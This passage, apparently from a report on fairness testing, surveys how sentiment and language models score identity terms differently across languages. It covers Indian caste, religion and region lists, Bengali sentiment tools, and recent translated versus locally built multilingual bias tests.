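| Italian | 0.014 | 0.062 | 0.010 | 0.060 |
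| Mexican | −0.022 | 0.091 | −0.003 | 0.004 |
| Russian | −0.026 | −0.124 | −0.010 | −0.088 |

A tester who used only English would conclude that the model slightly disfavours Mexicans, while one who used only Spanish would conclude that it favours them. Americans scored above average and Russians below average in all four languages.

The test showed no significant difference for gender alone, but that set had only 54 sentences. In the larger sets on race, religion and nationality, scores for men and women differed significantly in many languages.

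Differences between languages may also come from the training text. The models learned English, Spanish and Chinese sentiment from Amazon reviews, but Hebrew sentiment from comments on politicians' Facebook pages. They were less accurate in Hebrew (63% and 69%) than in the other languages (72% to 82%).

### Lists made for India and Bangladesh

A list that keeps only groups common to several languages would never include caste. Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP*, compiled English terms for India:

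- *Region:* words for people from each state and territory, such as "Kashmiri"
- *Religion:* Hindu, Muslim, Christian, Sikh, Buddhist and Jain
- *Caste:* Brahmin, Kshatriya, Vaishya, Shudra, Dalit, SC/ST (Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes) and OBC (Other Backward Classes)

The caste labels have been described as "broad (and overlapping)" categories. Most Dalits belong to the Scheduled Castes, so a gap between the scores for "Dalit" and "SC/ST" is weak evidence of how a scorer treats different people. OBC and SC/ST also differ from the other labels because they are official categories that often appear in news about job and university quotas. "SC" is ambiguous, since Indian headlines also use it for the Supreme Court.

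Bhatt and colleagues took real sentences from Indian news and magazines, using the same number for each term where possible so that no group's usual topics dominated. They then put every term for an attribute into the same set of sentences (357 for region, 1,050 for caste and 1,200 for religion). They scored the sentences with a small English model trained on film reviews.

Terms for people from Mizoram and Telangana lowered the score most, while terms for people from Rajasthan and Gujarat were among the ones that raised it most. "OBC" and "Dalit" also lowered it. For religion, "Muslim" and "Hindu" lowered the score, while "Jain" and "Christian" raised it. Hindus are the majority in India and Christians make up only 2.3% of the population, so the scorer didn't score the local majority higher, perhaps because it was trained on mostly Western text. But each group had only one label, so the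 low score for "OBC" might be due to the unfamiliar abbreviation.

Bhatt and colleagues also showed that using a list from another country can change which model looks more biased. They measured how strongly two language models linked first names with gendered words. MuRIL, which was trained on more Indian text than mBERT, seemed less biased than mBERT when tested with American names but had more stereotyped associations when tested with Indian names.

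Das and colleagues tested 13 Bengali sentiment tools on two locally important pairs, Hindu and Muslim and Bangladeshi and Indian, as well as on female and male. Some sentences named the group, while others used cues such as *jol* and *pani*, two words for water that suggest where a writer comes from. Ten tools leaned toward one nationality and two toward the other, while the split was five to four for both gender and religion. Each attribute had more than 11,000 pairs of sentences that named the groups, so even tiny differences can be statistically significant. These counts therefore show which way the tools leaned, but not whether the differences are harmful.

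A follow-up, *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025), trained two models on several Bengali sentiment datasets. When trained on one of these datasets, the two models showed opposite gender biases. Using local identity terms makes a test relevant, but its result still applies only to the model tested.

### Local or translated tests since 2025

Recent multilingual tests differ in how much they translate. The most local sentiment test comes from Naous, Savit and colleagues (2025), in *Camellia*, who worked with native speakers of nine Asian languages for a year. Even they translated some of their material:

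| Test | Groups or names | Sentences | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naous and colleagues | local names, dishes and places; Western ones translated | local social media posts, translated between four Indian languages | sentiment and other tasks |
| Elbouanani and colleagues | translated | translated | sentiment and other tasks |
| Sun | translated | local Reddit posts | stereotypes |
| *The Missing Minimal Pair* | translated | translated | stereotypes |

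Translated tests allow a direct comparison between languages, because the groups and sentences stay the same. Local tests are more likely to include the groups and phrases that matter, but a gap for Koreans in Japanese and a gap for Turks in German aren't measures of the same thing. Sun's test is only partly local, because the posts come from English, Spanish, French and German communities but the groups are always women and men, white and Black people, and Christians and Muslims.

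Naous and colleagues inserted Asian and then Western names, dishes or places into each post and counted how often models mislabeled the sentiment. Llama and Gemma tended to link Western items with negative sentiment, while Qwen often linked Asian ones with positive sentiment, especially in Indian languages. These items suggest a culture but don't name a group of people, so a low score for a sentence about lasagna is weak evidence of bias against Italians.

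Elbouanani and colleagues wrote their material in English, machine-translated it into Chinese and Russian, and had native speakers check the translations. The biases had the same direction in all three languages, but their average size was 0.203 in English and less than 0.09 in Chinese and Russian. Unlike the older models Levy and colleagues tested, these models did not favour China when prompted in Chinese, or Russia when prompted in Russian. This could be because the models are newer or because the test used names of countries instead of words for people. Elbouanani and colleagues warn that some differences between languages may come from the translation.

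Average bias can be similar in two languages even when the detailed results differ. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) reports almost the same average bias in English and Mandarin for eleven models (0.133 and 0.128). But the correlation between the two languages was only 0.56 for religion and 0.30 for gender, so results in one language were a poor guide to results in the other.

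Countries that share a language may need separate lists too, mainly because the relevant groups differ. A Spanish company may need to test "marroquí" (Moroccan), while a Mexican one may have more use for "guatemalteco" (Guatemalan). In Sun's test, models also chose the same answer more consistently for Australian posts than for Canadian ones, and for Mexican posts than for Spanish ones. The posts covered different topics, so the country may not be the cause.
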